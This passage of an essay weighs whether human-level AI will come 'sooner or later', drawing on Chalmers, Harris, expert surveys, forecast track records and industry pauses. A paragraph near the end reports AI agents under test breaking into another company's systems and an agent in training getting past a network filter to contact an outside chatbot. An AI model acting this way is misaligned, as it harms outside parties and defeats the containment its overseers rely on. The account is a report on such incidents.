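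Chalmers's "within centuries" is deliberately loose. When the engineer Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was a long way from human level, Chalmers replied that this casts doubt on predictions of years or perhaps decades, but hardly on predictions of centuries. Robin Hanson objected instead that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising test scores and cultural development would lead to far greater intelligence anyway. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson contrasts Chalmers's time frame with a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky favoured, in which a machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

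In his June 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the writer Sam Harris gave a more popular version of the argument. He said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming must reject one of three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. He said that people would eventually build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted", however slowly they worked, because "any progress is enough".

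That last claim is false as it stands. Suppose engineers cover 5 per cent of the distance to human-level AI this year, and in each later year make 90 per cent as much progress as the year before. They will improve their machines every year and never get more than halfway. Harris has to assume that progress won't slow too quickly, which is a stronger assumption than that people will keep improving their machines.

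Harris thought that only something terrible enough to destroy civilisation as we know it, such as a full-scale nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop progress permanently. How much such risks matter depends on how likely they are compared with success. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance of success and a 0.1 per cent chance of a permanent collapse, success comes first with a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 per cent. If the two chances are equal, the probability falls to 50 per cent. A collapse from which people recover would only delay success.

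Harris also said there is "no brake to pull". Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, so he took the possibility that people would choose to stop more seriously than Harris did. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) summarised Chalmers's conclusion about superintelligence as likely "but not quite inevitable", which is also a fair reading of "sooner or later" for human-level AI.

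### Who says "sooner or later", and who says "never"

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI often answer "sooner or later." In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, thought machines might take 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Hanson allowed about a century if brain emulation works, and two to four centuries if it doesn't.

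The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the most pessimistic about timing. He changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people, and answered "well over 100 years", perhaps many hundreds. He estimated 50 to 100 years for dog-level machines. Brooks thought Kurzweil's date was absurd, but he still gave a timescale rather than ruling such machines out.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* includes him in a chart of predicted dates and quotes his remark to *Time* that "it almost always takes longer". In an extract on Scroll.in from the book *2062*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh writes that computers will need at least half a century to match people, and possibly more than a century because nobody can predict breakthroughs. Walsh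 doubts that machines will then inevitably redesign themselves to become far more intelligent. That doubt counts against Harris's larger claim, but someone can share it and still expect human-level AI.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these people's opinions are not independent. Most of them believe the brain is a machine, and the rest of the argument follows fairly easily from that. People who have spent their careers on AI are also more likely than most to think it can succeed.

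Those who answer "never" have different reasons. Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody can model the brain well enough, van Rooij and colleagues think that nobody could find the right program in a reasonable time, and Bringsjord thinks that human minds can do things that no computer can. If any of them is right, the yearly chance for ordinary computers is practically zero and always will be. Earlier sections describe serious problems with their arguments, but their conclusion could still be true.

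Someone can accept that human-level AI is possible and still think it will never be built. They may expect the chance of building it each year to shrink, because the remaining problems are too hard and the money goes elsewhere, or because people decide they don't want it. The mathematics allows this, but only if the yearly chance falls quickly and stays low, and companies are currently spending more on AI than ever before.

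### What the surveys asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. The 170 respondents included 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and to give the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

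For each level of probability, respondents could also tick "never". Two people (1.2 per cent) did so for a 10 per cent chance, seven (4.1 per cent) for 50 per cent and 28 (16.5 per cent) for 90 per cent. Those 28 said only that they would never be 90 per cent sure of human-level AI, and someone who thinks it has an 85 per cent chance should tick the same box. The 16.5 per cent is therefore not the share of experts who think it will never happen. Only the two people who ruled out even a 10 per cent chance clearly expect that.

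Even these answers may not be very reliable. On an earlier question about promising research methods, 17.8 per cent, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet unless most of them skipped the next question, they then named a year by which there would be at least a 10 per cent chance of success. Only 31 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who found the subject silly may have been less likely to reply.

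Müller and Bostrom also report a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, in which many more people chose "never". Of 123 people there, 41 per cent said machines would never "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". "Every other aspect" is a very high standard, and some people may have taken it to include emotion or consciousness. On the same day, 14 per cent of 110 people said researchers would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

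A survey can also hide the difference between a distant date and "never". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes one that Oren Etzioni sent in 2016 to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He asked when superintelligence would arrive and offered four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Someone who expected it in 30 years had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in a thousand.

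The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, how likely it was that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median answer was 80 per cent in both groups. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give it about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

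The institute's standard is much higher than a typical person's performance. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The remaining 20 per cent therefore includes futures in which machines match an ordinary person but not an excellent one, cost too much, or arrive after 2100.

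Panellists also had to predict each other's opinions, which makes the result harder to interpret. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising an earlier report after a critic found an error involving this kind of question. If 80 per cent of people expect a majority to agree with a claim, that doesn't mean 80 per cent believe it, or that it has an 80 per cent chance of being true.

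In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The results are not forecasts of human-level AI, but Caviola and Saad are unusual in asking separately whether such systems are possible and whether anyone will create them. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73 per cent chance that someone will ever create one, and a 65 per cent chance that someone will do so by 2100. The first two figures suggest a chance of roughly 80 per cent that people will create digital minds if they can. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are especially important.

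### A forecast without a date

Building human-level intelligence in electronic circuitry even once would prove "sooner or later" right and "never" wrong. No number of failures could prove the reverse, because a later attempt might still succeed. Both claims are therefore hard to test, but "never" is riskier because it could be refuted at any time.

Failures can still count against "sooner or later" if its defenders state a yearly chance of success. Suppose someone in 1956 was 90 per cent sure that human-level AI was possible, and thought that if it was, each year had a 1 per cent chance of success. Bayes's rule would lower their confidence to about 82 per cent after 70 years without it, and to about 6 per cent after 500. A person who refuses to name any chance or date never has to make this adjustment, and so should get no credit for having been right.

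People who named dates have often been wrong. Chalmers lists several predictions of greater-than-human machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it would come by 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, would come by 2021. Yudkowsky relied on trends in computer hardware, and by 2010 he had disowned the date and the argument. The novelist Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 hasn't ended yet. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists that Müller and Bostrom describe, 17 per cent chose 20 years (1992) for adult human-level intelligence and 19 per cent chose 50 years (2022).

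These failures are much better evidence against the methods used to choose the dates than against human-level AI itself. Good's machine did not appear in 2000, but this hardly affects the case for one in 2100, unless the same bad reasoning supports both. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made, which suggests that many of the dates were not real estimates.

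Hubert Dreyfus thought that optimism about AI usually rests on a "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Researchers get an early success and assume that more work of the same kind will take them all the way, but someone who climbs a hill has no reason to expect to reach the sky. Dreyfus was right that early success is weak evidence of final success, and several approaches to AI have started well and then stalled. His comparison is less convincing about the goal itself, because human brains already have human-level intelligence, whereas nobody has ever climbed to the sky. The doubt is whether any particular method will get there. Each ability that machines gain also leaves fewer that could prove impossible for them, though the last few might be the hardest.

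Forecasters have also underestimated progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A reader pointed out that this was 5 of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them, so the jump was smaller than it sounds. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

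Something similar happened in the institute's 2026 survey. The evaluation organisation METR measures the software tasks AI systems can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that any system could complete 80 per cent of the time were about an hour and a half long. The median expert surveyed expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR announced a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

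Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which AI systems did worse than forecasters expected, though it says this may have been chance. It also points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. A forecaster who is wrong about a programming test may therefore still be right about when human-level AI will arrive.

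Some forecasters do change their dates when the evidence changes. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Revising a forecast this way is better than repeating "in 25 years" for half a century. The revisions also show how little anyone knows about the date, since a year of news can move a careful forecast in either direction.

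### Can people decide to stop?

When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent human-level AI, they agreed that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers thought it unclear whether anyone could prevent it indefinitely. In February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that the AI company Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is much the same reasoning as at West Point.

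Later that year, companies did pause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that gave them tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

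Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a wider slowdown in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the industry needed to pace itself. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

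So there is a brake, contrary to what Harris said in 2016, and at least one leading company has used it. But OpenAI paused to make its systems safer and then continue, and Amodei wrote about the pace of the work, not about ending it. Such measures delay human-level AI and may make it safer, but they don't prevent it. If the chance of success is a steady 1 per cent a year, a complete ten-year halt lowers the chance of success within a century only from 63 to 60 per cent and doesn't change the chance of eventual success.

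A ban on the research would have to last, and its chance of failing accumulates over time in the same way as the research's chance of succeeding. If a worldwide ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. But if that 2 per cent falls by a tenth each year, as people get used to the ban and enforcement improves, the ban has an 82 per cent chance of lasting forever. It is therefore no safer to infer that someone will break the ban sooner or later than to infer that someone will build the machine.

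Some bans do seem to last. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but many countries forbid cloning people, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Few people have much to gain from human cloning, though, while a machine that could do most jobs would be worth an enormous amount to its owner. A ban on human-level AI would have to withstand that incentive in every country able to build it.
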